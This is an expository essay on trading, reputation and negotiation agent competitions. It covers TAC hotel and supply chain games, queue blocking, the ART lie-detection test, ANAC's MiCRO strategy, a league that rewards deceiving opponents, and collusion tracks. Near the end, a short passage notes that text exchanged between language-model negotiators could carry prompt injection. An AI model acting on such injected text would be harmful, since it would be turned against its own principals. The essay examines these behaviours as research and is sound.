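Here t is the time in seconds and x_a is a hidden number between 10 and 90, different for each flight. If x_a was 90, for instance, halfway through the game x(t) was 50 and the price rose by an average of $20 at each change. Agents now had to weigh the cost of waiting to buy a flight against what they might learn about hotel prices.

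Livingagents, an agent from the company Living Systems AG, won the 2001 Trading Agent Competition. It planned every trip at the start of each game using average hotel prices from earlier rounds, bought the flights, and bid high enough to be sure of the rooms. It did not revise its hotel bids after that. It averaged 3,670 points over the 24 games of the final, against 3,622 for ATTac, which used machine learning to predict prices and revised its bids every minute. Wellman and colleagues calculated that livingagents had been assigned more favorable clients by chance, and that correcting for this would put ATTac ahead by 3,664 to 3,604.

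Livingagents could ignore prices because its rivals responded to them. When a hotel became expensive, the adaptive agents looked for alternatives, which kept the price down for everyone. Wellman and colleagues argue that if all eight agents had copied livingagents, hotel prices would have risen sharply and most trips would have lost money. Like Kaplan's sniper, livingagents depended on other programs to find a sensible price.

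### Measuring progress from year to year

A higher score in a later year doesn't prove that an agent has improved, because the opponents and the rules have changed too. One way to check is to enter an old program again. In 2001 the organisers put the previous year's top scorer into the seeding round, changing one line so that it bid before the first hotel closed. It came 13th of 19 with 2,412 points, while the leader had 3,164. This suggests that agents had improved, although the old program's designers had built it for different rules.

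Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003), in *Trading agents competing*, also measured how well the agents as a group shared out the rooms and tickets. They calculated the best possible allocation with full knowledge of every client's wishes, then compared its value with what the agents achieved, counting the cost of flights in both. The 2001 finalists reached 85.7% of the best possible value and the 2002 finalists 89.1%. In 2002, the figure rose from 67.0% in the qualifying round to 75.7% in the seeding round and 87.7% in the semi-finals, partly because weak agents dropped out.

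Those figures are less impressive when compared with a simple alternative. Giving each agent an equal share of the rooms and tickets to arrange for its own clients would have achieved 95.2% in 2002. The agents had little to gain from trading because their clients came from the same random distribution, and the auctions made them plan without knowing which rooms they would get. The figures show that trading programs got better at coping with this market, but they don't show that the market was a good way to allocate hotel rooms.

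### Half-price parts on the first day

In 2003 the competition added a supply chain game. Six agents ran rival computer manufacturers for a simulated year of 220 days. Each day an agent had 15 seconds to order components from eight suppliers, plan production and bid for customers' orders. The agent with the highest profit won, and any stock left at the end had no value.

The suppliers priced components by a fixed formula:

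price = base price × (1 − ½ × free capacity ÷ total capacity),

where both capacities covered the days until delivery. Suppose a supplier can make 500 units a day and an order is due in 100 days, so its total capacity is 50,000 units. With 40,000 of those still free, it charges 60% of the base price, and as it fills up the price approaches 100%. On the first day, which the organisers numbered day 0, nobody had ordered anything, so every component cost half its base price. It could never be cheaper. Customers were willing to pay between 75% and 125% of the base price of a computer's parts, so parts bought on day 0 looked like an almost certain profit.

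A real supplier with no orders might also offer a discount. The game was unusual because all the suppliers started with empty order books at the same time and let agents buy most of a year's parts at the discounted price. A real supplier that received six enormous orders at once would probably have raised its price. In the game, the supplier picked agents in random order and served their requests one at a time. Gini says in *To compete or not compete?* that this random choice almost dictated the outcome.

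*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, gives the account of the University of Michigan team, whose agent was called Deep Maize. An agent called TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component on day 0 of its first qualifying game. Other agents followed with increasingly large orders. Nobody discussed the trick on the competition's message boards, but by the second seeding round, all nine agents ranked above Deep Maize were using it.

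Each agent had good reason to order parts early, but together they ruined the market. They had to order before they knew how many computers customers would want, and demand could vary fourfold. Once they had paid for the parts, selling a computer at almost any price was better than throwing the parts away, so prices collapsed when demand was low. An agent that didn't order early did even worse, because the other agents' orders had taken up the suppliers' capacity and raised the price of what remained.

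Deep Maize was good at predicting demand and adjusting its orders, but this was of little use if agents bought everything on day 0, so its team decided to block the early orders. On day 0, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component (170 days' production) for delivery by day 30. No supplier could deliver that, so each would offer a partial delivery on day 30 and the full amount much later, and reserve its capacity while it waited for an answer. Rivals whose requests came next in the queue found almost nothing available. Deep Maize then accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units, and turned down the rest.

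The game's designers had foreseen this kind of blocking and tried to discourage it by giving agents that refused offers lower priority with the supplier later on. But most agents did their buying on day 0, so priority on later days was worth little, and the team judged the penalty acceptable. It kept the move secret until the second semi-final. Halfway through the first game, someone asked in the tournament's chat room, "why we can't get hard disks?"

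The two heats of that semi-final turned out very differently:

| | First-day orders (average units per supplier and component) | Average profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat with Deep Maize blocking** | 27,377 | $7.02 million |
| **Heat without Deep Maize** | 70,744 | −$17.51 million |

The heats contained different agents, so the table alone can't show that blocking caused the difference. Across all the semi-final and final games, agents earned an average of $3.97 million with blocking and lost an average of $4.02 million without it, but this gap was only marginally statistically significant. After adjusting for customer demand, Estelle and colleagues estimated an average profit of $5.20 million with blocking and an average loss of $1.41 million without it. Blocking helped most when demand was low. When demand was very high, it seems to have reduced profits, because large early orders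 would have been profitable.

Deep Maize finished second. The winner, RedAgent, bought parts throughout the year and so depended less on the first day. One team had jammed the queue to stop rivals from getting what they wanted, but this made the average rival richer, which shows that hostile-looking actions are not always harmful. A sound pricing rule would still have been better, because the whole field's profits depended on that team's willingness to jam the queue.

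The organisers first tried to fix the game in 2004, but day-0 buying continued. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) reports later work showing that no reasonable storage charge would have stopped it. For 2005 the organisers changed how suppliers behaved, and the problem largely disappeared. Much the same had happened with the hotel auctions, where a penalty for inactivity failed but a new closing rule worked. In both games, agents accepted or avoided a small penalty as long as the unwanted behaviour was still rewarded.

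### Replaying a tournament as a game

Estelle and colleagues wanted to know whether the rush had been a mistake or a sensible response to the rules. They used empirical game analysis to estimate which strategies survive when other agents adapt. In a made-up market with three agents, for example, each one either rushes to buy on the first day or waits. The analyst runs many games with each possible mix of the two strategies, corrects the profits for luck, such as high demand, and enters the averages in a table.

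| Number rushing | Profit of each agent that rushes | Profit of each agent that waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 |
| 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | −5 | – |

The analyst then checks whether any agent would gain by switching. If all three wait, one of them can raise its profit from 8 to 14 by rushing. If one is already rushing, a second can raise its profit from 4 to 6 by rushing too. With two rushing, the last agent loses 2 by waiting but would lose 5 by rushing, so it keeps waiting. Neither rusher would gain by switching, because waiting would cut its profit from 6 to 4. Two rushers and one waiter therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The three agents earn a total of 10, but would have earned 24 if they had all waited.

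There is also an equilibrium in which every agent rushes with the same probability p. Rushing gains an agent 6 if neither of the others rushes, gains it 2 if one does and costs it 3 if both do. The two choices are equally good when

6(1 − p)² + 2 × 2p(1 − p) − 3p² = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.69. Each agent then expects a profit of about 1.5, compared with 8 if they all waited. A tournament in which only one agent had discovered the trick would have reported that rushing earns 14.

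For the real game, Estelle and colleagues wrote two versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how aggressively they bought on day 0, and ran at least 30 games for each mix of the two. Each additional aggressive agent cut the six agents' combined profit by about $20.9 million. Even so, the stable mix, in which no agent could gain by switching versions, had four aggressive agents and two ordinary ones. In the equilibrium where every agent used the same probabilities, each was aggressive 82% of the time and had an expected loss of $9.59 million.

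Adding a blocker turned the expected loss into a profit of $5.92 million or $7.01 million, depending on which of two equilibria the agents reached. Choosing the wrong version of the agent then cost at most about $1 million, compared with $10.6 million without a blocker. When agents could also choose to block, they did so 58% of the time in the equilibrium where all agents used the same probabilities. Deep Maize's success with blocking was therefore not a one-off. However, the experiments used variants of a single agent, so they isolate the effect of early buying but don't reproduce the variety of agents in the tournament.

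### What the final ranking had missed

Jordan and colleagues applied the method to six programs that different teams had released after the 2005 tournament. These programs could fill the six places in a game in 462 different mixes. Because each game used seven processors for an hour, the researchers cut the number of mixes to 56 by assigning programs to places in pairs. They ran at least 28 valid games of each mix. To find an equilibrium, they started with equal shares of all six programs and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than average, until the shares settled.

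TacTex had won the 2005 final with an average profit of $4.74 million, against $1.60 million for the runner-up, but its share in the equilibrium was only 11%. PhantAgent, which had gone out in the semi-finals with an average loss of $6.64 million, had the largest share at 40%. Mertacor, third in the final, had 38%. In 30 of the 35 mixes without Mertacor, the most profitable switch any pair could make was to Mertacor.

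One reason is that most programs did badly against copies of themselves. They went after the same opportunities, made the same predictions and sometimes ordered parts on the same days. PhantAgent suffered least from this. Designers had no need to prepare for copies, because each team had only one agent in the tournament. In the replay, the researchers entered programs in pairs, so every program always faced at least one copy of itself. TacTex had another disadvantage because its released version could not learn from one game to the next, as its tournament version had. The tournament measured which program beat that year's opponents, while the replay estimated which programs teams would end up using if they could copy one another, so the replay does not show that PhantAgent was the real champion.

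The replays for 2006 exposed an avoidable mistake by the Deep Maize team, which had changed its agent between the semi-final and the final, where it came third. The semi-final version did better in the replays. Against the equilibrium mix of 2006 programs, an agent that switched to the version used in the final lost about $950,000, while one that switched to the semi-final version lost nothing.

The method was also a better test of progress than comparing scores from different years. Under the 2005 rules, three leading programs from 2006 each earned between $4.2 million and $5.3 million more than the equilibrium mix of 2005 programs when they joined it. The 2005 TacTex came last of 11 programs against the 2006 mix, while its successor tied for first.

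### When entrants write the rules

In 2007 the competition reversed the roles with a market design game called CAT (TAC backwards), in which the organisers supplied the traders and each team wrote the rules of an exchange. A team's program decided which offers to accept, how to match buyers with sellers, how to price their trades and what fees to charge. The traders learned from experience which exchange was most profitable for them and moved between exchanges from day to day.

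An exchange's daily score was the sum of its share of all traders, its share of all exchanges' profits, and the proportion of offers on its market that led to a trade. This made it hard to win by pursuing only one of these. High fees raised profits until traders left. Accepting every offer attracted traders but left many offers unmatched.

Entrants still planned around the end of the game. The champion, IAMwildCAT, and another entry, jackaroo, sharply raised their fees in the last days, when driving traders away no longer mattered. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have a similar reason to defect in the last round. The organisers had kept secret which days would count and scored each day's profit as a share of the total, so even a huge profit on one day could add no more than 1 point. Niu and colleagues found that the late increases did little for the final scores.

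Each game of the 2007 contest took about eight hours, and technical problems left time for only two. Some teams missed parts of these games because they lost their connections or announced invalid fees. Niu and colleagues, who had helped to organise the contest, reran it ten times with eight of the entries. IAMwildCAT won again, with 240 points to 209 for the runner-up. But when the researchers matched exchanges in pairs, IAMwildCAT lost narrowly, by 0.61 points a day to 0.62, to PersianCat, which had finished sixth in the contest. PersianCat won the tournament the following year and jackaroo won the year after, although the researchers didn't know how much either had changed by then.

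They also added MetroCat, a simple exchange they had designed, which used past trades to accept only offers likely to find a match. It beat every entry in the paired games. They then ran a series of games in which an exchange's score in one game determined how many days it could operate in the next. By the eighth game, only MetroCat was left. Its success shows how much the entrants could have improved, but its designers had also built the arena and designed MetroCat around what they knew of the scoring. The result is weaker evidence of how to run a real stock exchange.

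The choice of traders mattered as much as the choice of rivals. The organisers used four standard trading strategies, and entrants knew which four but not the proportions (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2008, *Characterizing Effective Auction Mechanisms*). In *Mertacor 2009 Demystified*, Stavrogiannis and Mitkas tested their own exchange against six others with one type of trader at a time. Their exchange came first with three of the types, though in one case by only 0.427 to 0.425, and last with the fourth. They traced the failure to their method of estimating the market-wide equilibrium price, which was much less accurate for that type. An average over all four types would have hidden this weakness, even though it could have decided the result with a different mix of traders.

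### Were the competitions worth the effort?

Stone thinks that the benefits of competitions outweigh the hazards, but that most of the research value lies in the work around the event. A fixed deadline forces teams to build a complete agent instead of perfecting one part. A shared environment lets them compare ideas directly. Each contest also leaves behind agents that independent groups have seriously tried to make good, and these test a new technique much better than a weak opponent written by the technique's inventor.

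The main hazard on his list is an obsession with winning, especially for money, because it encourages teams to keep successful methods secret. TAC gave no cash prizes and rewarded winners with invitations to publish. This policy encouraged openness more after the event than during it. Teams kept quiet about day-0 orders, and the Michigan team kept its blocking move secret, which shows that prestige alone can make competitors hide what they know.

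Another hazard is overfitting. Stone's answer is to repeat the contest, so that everyone learns the arena's tricks and more general skills decide the result. There is some evidence for this. In 2000, agents differed most in how well they assigned rooms and tickets to clients, but by 2001 many solved that problem perfectly with published methods and competed on strategy instead. However, repetition also spreads any strategy that wins, such as the first-day rush in the supply chain game, which ended only when the rules changed.

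Costs can also rise until newcomers have no chance, as Stone says happened in computer chess when the leading teams built special hardware. He suggests sharing code and making the rules slightly harder each year, so that experienced teams also have something new to solve. Gini instead emphasises the need for stable rules. She complains that software changes in a RoboCup contest on disaster rescue made it impossible to run earlier years' agents. The supply chain game came close to meeting both needs. Its 2006 rules differed a little from those of 2005, but the older agents still ran, so Jordan and colleagues could compare the two years.

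*Competitive Benchmarking* (Ketter and Symeonidis, 2012), which makes the organisers' case, describes a yearly cycle in which teams built agents, competed, published their code, ran experiments on one another's programs and returned with better ones. The competitions attracted more than 350 entries from 2002 on, and over 30 research groups took part regularly. Gini counts 54 papers on the supply chain game between 2003 and 2007, plus 51 describing individual agents, but warns that the number of papers is not a measure of their quality. She also describes a version of the game server that can replay the same random events, so that researchers can change one agent and see the effect.

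Much less seems to have reached real markets. Ketter and Symeonidis, who had good reason to advertise successes, acknowledge that real trading made only limited use of such methods. They attribute this to the secrecy of commercial markets, which prevents open comparison. In their table of the games, they rate the travel game's relevance to real problems as "basic" and that of the supply chain, market design and advertising games as "partial". They rate only Power TAC, a simulated electricity market, as "full", and it had not yet officially launched.

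Some companies took an interest in the tournaments. Living Systems used its agent from the travel tournament to demonstrate its software platform, and Ford Motor Company worked with the University of Michigan on a supply chain entry. Neither case shows that a company made money by using a tournament agent in its business. Wellman and colleagues point out that owners of successful trading programs have good reason not to reveal them, so such evidence would be hard to find. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the methods had no influence, though it also gives no grounds for calling the competitions a commercial success.

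Some findings depend less on the details of the arena. Late bidding is also common in online auctions with a fixed closing time, so an organiser who sets a known deadline should expect it. Most of the 2001 entrants worked on predicting prices and timing purchases, which are problems for any buyer. By contrast, Wellman and colleagues concede that real markets rarely close auctions at random, and an agent tuned to random closing would need rebuilding before it could book hotel rooms in a real market.

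## Reputation and negotiation tournaments since 2006

The market software in the Santa Fe and TAC markets carried out every trade, so programs did not have to judge whether a seller would deliver. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed removed that guarantee. Fullam, Klos and colleagues wrote in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* that researchers had invented many methods for deciding which agents to trust but had no common benchmark for them. The testbed let researchers compare these methods in a shared competition, where entrants bought information from rivals who were free to lie. It hosted international contests in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

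### Appraising paintings with a rival's help

Each ART agent appraised paintings for clients, who paid $100 an appraisal. The paintings came from ten eras, and the simulator gave each agent a different level of expertise in each era. An agent could pay a rival $10 for a second opinion. For $1 it could ask one rival how reliable another was, and this was the "reputation" in the contest's name. The rival could answer honestly, make up a number, or keep the money and send nothing. After each round the more accurate agents got more clients, and the agent with the most money at the end won.

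Agents also chose how much to spend on their own appraisals. If an agent spent C dollars on a painting worth v, its typical error (the standard deviation) was

(s + 0.5/C) × v,

where s was low for an expert and reached 1 for a novice. For a $1,000 painting and s = 0.5, spending $1 gives a typical error of $1,000, spending $4 gives $625 and spending $20 gives $525. No amount of money brings it below $500. But averaging two independent appraisals that each have a typical error of $625 brings it down to $442, so one honest second opinion could be worth more than any amount of extra work.

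The University of Southampton's agent, IAM, beat 16 others in 2006. In the final it made an average profit of $131,583, against $103,023 for the runner-up. *The ART of IAM*, by Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, explains that the agent spent $4 on every appraisal because spending more improved accuracy little. IAM estimated each rival's typical error from its past opinions, and gave a rival with twice the error of another a quarter of the weight.

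IAM also tested its rivals for lying. Even the worst honest appraiser, a novice spending $1, has a typical error of 1.5 times the painting's value. An honest agent therefore has less than a 1% chance of missing by at least 2.85 times the value on each of five opinions in a row. Once IAM calculated a probability above 95% that a rival was cheating, it stopped buying from that rival and spent only one cent on each appraisal it sold to that rival.

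This test catches only crude lies. A rival that always reported double the true value would pass it, although IAM would gradually give its opinions less weight. The liars in the final were less careful. Opinions that IAM received from one finalist, Joey, had a typical error of more than 1,000 times the painting's value. IAM could also check every opinion against the painting's true value after each round, which few buyers of advice can do.

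### Winning without reputation

IAM, the winner, never paid for reputation information. Only one of the five finalists did, and it accounted for about 1% of that agent's spending. The runner-up, Neil, put 7% of its spending into rivals' opinions, and Joey reached the final without buying any. An agent could therefore win a reputation contest while ignoring reputation, and do well while hardly trusting its rivals.

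Teacy and colleagues give two reasons. Each game had only five agents, so each agent could learn about all the others directly. The rules also didn't define what a reputation score meant, beyond requiring a number between 0 and 1. One agent might report a variance and another a standard deviation, and the buyer would have to guess which. The result is weak evidence about marketplaces with thousands of sellers, where a buyer rarely meets the same one twice. The organisers had acknowledged early on that using a single setting was a limitation, but thought entrants needed a common task to be comparable.

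All five finalists also sent more opinions than they received payment for. If buyers had paid for every opinion, IAM would still have won, but its lead would have shrunk from 28% to 4%, and Joey would have risen from last place to third. Teacy and colleagues couldn't tell whether the testbed or the agents were at fault, and some of the opinions may have been unsolicited. A competition in which entrants pay one another needs a record matching each payment to a delivery, because bookkeeping errors could otherwise affect the ranking.

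IAM's strategy won again in 2007. *Finding an Evolutionarily Stable Strategy in Agent Reputation and Trust* argues that a single game among all 16 entrants can't identify the best strategy, and reports that other strategies could beat IAM's once it had become dominant. Like Kaplan's sniper, IAM's strategy did best when few agents used it. The 2008 winner, Uno2008, did include reputation in its trust model, along with its own experience and how certain other agents claimed to be.

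### How two programs haggle

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. It began with 7 participants and had attracted more than 850 by 2025, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The most recent edition ended in Bremen on 20 August 2026.

Most ANAC negotiations use the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until they agree or reach the deadline, which in many editions was 180 seconds. Each agent has a private utility function that scores every possible deal from 0 to 1. If the talks fail, each agent gets a fixed score called its reservation value.

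Suppose a buyer and a seller are negotiating the price and delivery date of a computer. The buyer cares mostly about price, and the seller mostly about having time to build the computer.

| Deal | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|
| $800, this week | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $800, next month | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| $900, this week | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| $900, next month | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| $1,000, this week | 0.30 | 0.40 |
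| $1,000, next month | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Both agents start with their favourite deal and work down their own lists. The buyer offers $800 this week, and the seller replies with $1,000 next month. The buyer then offers $800 next month. The seller would get 0.60 from that but is still holding out for 0.80, so it asks for $900 next month. The buyer tries $900 this week. The seller's next-best deal is $800 next month, so it proposes that, and the buyer accepts on the seventh move.

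Some editions penalized delay with a discount factor, δ. A deal worth u before discounting is worth u × δ^t, where t is the share of the available time that has passed. If the deadline is ten moves and δ is 0.8 for both agents, the deal on move seven is worth 0.60 to the buyer and 0.51 to the seller. If the seller had accepted the same terms on move four, the deal would have been worth 0.64 to the buyer and 0.55 to the seller.

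ANAC has used several measures of success. If only individual utility counts, the seller in the example should hold out for $900 next month. By social welfare, the sum of both agents' utilities, $800 next month is better, with 1.30 against 1.15. The $800 deal is also the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their reservation values (here taken as zero). The 2022 contest measured both individual utility and social welfare, according to an entrant's paper, *ChargingBoul* (2025). In 2025 the main league combined individual utility with distance from the Nash solution.

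### MiCRO, the strategy with no model of its opponent

Most successful ANAC agents tried to predict how far their opponent would concede, then refused to settle for less. Entrants used increasingly elaborate statistics for this prediction, which is called opponent modelling. It works well against opponents that concede on a fixed schedule. But if all the other agents wait to see how far their opponent will concede, the best reply is to make a high demand and hold to it while they adapt.

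In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, De Jonge (2022) tested whether the modelling was necessary. His strategy, MiCRO, is the one both agents follow in the example above. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its own list. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

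MiCRO beat or tied with the top agents from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 contests. Against the three best from 2018, for example, it averaged 0.641, just ahead of Beta One with 0.636. The 2018 and 2019 agents had been designed for somewhat different rules, but MiCRO did as well against the 2012 and 2013 agents, which were playing the game they were designed for.

De Jonge scored each agent with and without matches against copies of itself. TheFawkes, one of the top agents of 2013, averaged only 0.395 against itself, while two MiCRO agents averaged 0.745 each. TheFawkes came last of four with these matches included and tied for third without them. Including matches between copies favours agents that would still work if everyone adopted them.

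MiCRO did so well partly because of the design of the negotiation problems, which ANAC calls domains. In most of them, the fairest deal was about equally far down both agents' rankings, so two agents conceding one step at a time met near it. De Jonge calculated where they would meet in 35 domains, and in 29 of them each side's guaranteed utility was within 0.1 of its value in the Nash solution. He saw no obvious reason for this.

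ANAC's agents load each domain at the start of a negotiation, which prevents tuning to one list of deals but not to a shape that all the lists share. In a lopsided domain, an opponent might have dozens of deals that are almost equally good for it. It could offer them one after another, conceding almost nothing, while MiCRO made a real concession each time. De Jonge proposed MiCRO as a benchmark and warned against using it in practice.

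When MiCRO entered ANAC itself in 2022, it came only 9th of 19, but the following year it came second of 15. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that a later analysis treated the 2022 results as a game, as Jordan and colleagues had done for trading agents, and found that MiCRO formed the best equilibrium in the field.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues then extended MiCRO to negotiations between three agents, where all three must accept a deal. Their version concedes only as fast as the slowest of the others. If it matched the fastest, two such agents would keep conceding to each other while the third held out for a better deal. In a replay with the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018, MiCRO had the highest average score at 0.814, though its lead over the 2018 winner (0.805) may have been due to chance. The 2015 winner, Atlas3, came last despite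 reaching agreement 99% of the time.

In the researchers' own results, MiCRO was the worst of the four choices against one copy of itself and one copy of PonPoko, the 2017 winner. It is therefore not strategically dominant, though they call it "strategically dominant or at least highly competitive". The stronger finding is that three MiCRO agents form an equilibrium worth 0.837 to each, while the only other equilibrium, three copies of PonPoko, is worth 0.746 to each.

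### A new problem every year

ANAC's organisers have often changed the task. In 2013 they let agents learn from earlier sessions, in 2014 they introduced very large domains with more complicated preferences, and in 2015 they moved to three-party negotiations. In 2019 agents had only partial knowledge of their own preferences. In 2025 an agent negotiated with several others in turn, like a job hunter who collects offers and keeps the best. Two entries tied for first place that year. One searched a tree of possible future deals, and the other ignored them and used machine learning to decide how fast to concede.

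Despite these changes, De Jonge found that the simple domains of 2010 to 2013 were still the default test for new methods a decade later. Researchers also adopted entrants' published programs as standard opponents, sometimes in a weaker form. For instance, *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) tested a learning method on 50 ANAC domains, but against a simplified agent that picked at random from a set of highly ranked offers, so its results are weak evidence about the agents that competed.

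The supply chain league (SCML), which started in 2019, kept its rules steadier. Each entrant manages a factory and negotiates with suppliers and customers at the same time, aiming for the highest profit. The entrants are each other's suppliers and customers, so most prices depend on what they negotiate, whereas suppliers in the 2003 trading game followed a pricing formula that entrants learned to exploit.

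According to Aydoğan and colleagues, every SCML finalist from 2020 onward could beat the previous year's winner, but this began to change in 2025, although the rules were the same as in 2024 and entrants had the earlier programs' code. In the simpler OneShot track, the 2024 winner scored highest, with 1.0915 against 1.0896 for the best new entry. In the Standard track, only one new agent beat the 2024 winner. For the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb about costs and risks instead of elaborate opponent models.

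One explanation is that entrants had come close to the best these rules allow. Practice results ANAC (2026) posted before the next final suggest otherwise for the Standard track, where the 2025 winner, AS0, ranked only tenth of 22. In OneShot, however, two of the 2025 winners were still in the top five.

### Collusion as an event of its own

After the Southampton affair, the prisoner's dilemma organisers tried to limit teams of cooperating programs, but SCML's organisers gave such teams a separate competition. ANAC (2020) invited entries for a standard track and a collusion track, with prizes in both. The standard track allowed only one copy of each agent in a simulated market, which made collusion between copies impossible, according to SCML's documentation. In the collusion track, several copies of the same agent could meet and help one another.

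Copies of an agent might sell to one another at good prices, refuse to supply rivals or keep their promises to one another. The scoring rule determines which of these tactics helps. Southampton's slave programs could score badly without hurting the team because only the master's score mattered. If all the copies' results count towards one score, moving profit from one copy to another gains nothing, so the team has to take business from outsiders or waste less.

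*Agent Merchant*, an entrant's account of the 2020 league, reports that agents were ranked by their median score across all simulations. Using the median limits what a team can gain from a few very high-scoring games. An agent with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 100 has an average of 22.8 but a median of 4. However, the median also hides rare disasters, which makes it a poor choice for a security contest.

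The same program played in both tracks in 2020, so an organiser could compare its results with and without copies of itself to estimate how much the copies helped. This is a cleaner experiment than trying to catch secret partners, but it covers only open collusion between identical programs, not private agreements between people who submit separate entries. The collusion track was still running in 2023, but the 2025 and 2026 leagues had only the Standard and OneShot tracks.

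### Diplomacy, the league that had no winner

ANAC's Diplomacy league tested whether negotiation helped. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies in Europe, make deals about their moves and then all move at once. A program can do well by making good deals or by moving its armies cleverly, and the final ranking doesn't show which, so the organisers compared entrants with a program that played without negotiating.

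*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (de Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of the negotiation algorithms from 2017 or 2018 did significantly better than that program. Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, still won the 2017 league. For 2018 the organisers required entrants to beat the standard agent, and they named no winner because nobody did. IIIA-CSIC's *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*, a results page from the Spanish research institute, lists Kawata and Fujita as winners again in 2019. Entrants faced the same requirement that year, so negotiation had probably begun to help at least one team.

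Frigate's first place in 2017 shows that a ranking can mean little without a baseline. SCML's organisers have since reserved the right to require a minimum score for a prize. A security contest could require every defender to beat both an agent that refuses all offers and one with no special defences.

### Points for deception

Agents in ANAC could always lie by making offers that misrepresented what they wanted, but in 2026 the main league began to reward it. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes bananas least but pretends to love them. She then "gives up" the bananas in return for the apples and cherries, and Bart thinks he has done well.

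Each agent had to estimate its opponent's preferences. The software compared each estimate with the truth and turned the match into an accuracy score, τ, from 0 (exactly the wrong order) to 1 (exactly the right order). Agent A's total was

advantage + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B)),

where its advantage was the share it obtained of the most it could have gained above its reservation value. If A's estimate scored 0.8 and B's scored 0.5, A got 0.62 of the extra point and B got 0.38. An agent could therefore gain by reading its opponent well or by being hard to read.

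The extra point was worth as much as a perfect deal, so an agent that completely misled its opponent and then walked away without a deal could score as much as one that got everything it wanted but lost the contest of estimates. The rules gave none of the point to an agent without an opponent model. MiCRO would have got none of it, even though it can't be misled about its opponent's preferences because it never tries to guess them. The league measured skill at deceiving and at seeing through deception, but it penalised the simplest defence, which is to ignore what the other side seems to want.

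Agents also faced no lasting penalty for deception. They met the same opponents several times, but the rules forbade them to store anything between negotiations, so a victim couldn't refuse to deal with a known liar. ART's agents could refuse, and IAM made good use of this. An organiser who wants to know whether honesty benefits an agent has to let agents remember one another. ART made it easy to recognise cheats, though, because they couldn't come back under a new name.

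The rules required teams to develop their agents independently but let one person co-author up to three, which leaves some room for sock puppets. A helper could submit no opponent model, which would give its partner the whole extra point, and then accept the partner's favourite deal, bringing the partner's total to 2 points. If a normal match is worth about 1 point, one such helper in a field of 32 would raise its partner's average by about 3%. First and second place were 1.2% apart on the practice leaderboard that ANAC froze before the final. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, and others would have a good chance of spotting it afterwards because ANAC publishes all entries' source code.

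ANAC also disqualifies anyone who exploits a bug. Entrants can lie through their offers, but they can't impersonate another agent, tamper with messages or attack a rival's software. An offer in the main league is a choice from a fixed list, so it can't carry hidden instructions. These contests therefore provide evidence about bargaining with liars, but almost none about attacks on the negotiating agent itself. In 2026, the separate league for negotiating with humans came closer to testing such attacks by letting agents exchange text along with their offers. Language-model agents, which have had their own negotiation contests, read such text as part of their input, so an opponent can use it for prompt injection.

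## Poker and Go programs against opponents built to beat them

Entrants in the negotiation leagues prepared for a whole field of rivals, but a real attacker can choose one target, study it and build a program only to beat it. Researchers who did this to some of the strongest poker and Go programs found that a program can beat almost everyone it meets and still lose badly to an opponent made for it.

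### Measuring the worst case

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock would gain nothing, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Paper is the best response, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

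Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a strategy σ as

ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ)).

Here b(σ) is the best response to σ, u(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns against it, and v is what a perfect player can be sure of earning. In rock, paper, scissors, v is 0, so the formula gives 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

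A low exploitability doesn't win tournaments, though, as the random player's average score of zero shows.

### Two winners in one poker competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006 with two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that each pair of programs in the main event played 40,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats the second time.

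Even so, a program's overall result depended heavily on which other programs had entered. Monash BPP lost 0.72 small bets per hand to Hyperborean and 0.53 to BluffBot (a small bet is the fixed bet of the early rounds), but it won 1.17 per hand from a weak program called Teddy. Its average was −0.03, almost break-even, but would have been −0.62 without Teddy.

Later competitions therefore named two winners in each game. The total bankroll rule adds up all the chips a program wins. The instant run-off rule, like Billings's second event, removes the program with the lowest winnings, recalculates the totals from the matches among the rest, and repeats this until one is left. Chips won from weak opponents count toward the total bankroll, but the run-off stops counting them once those opponents are removed.

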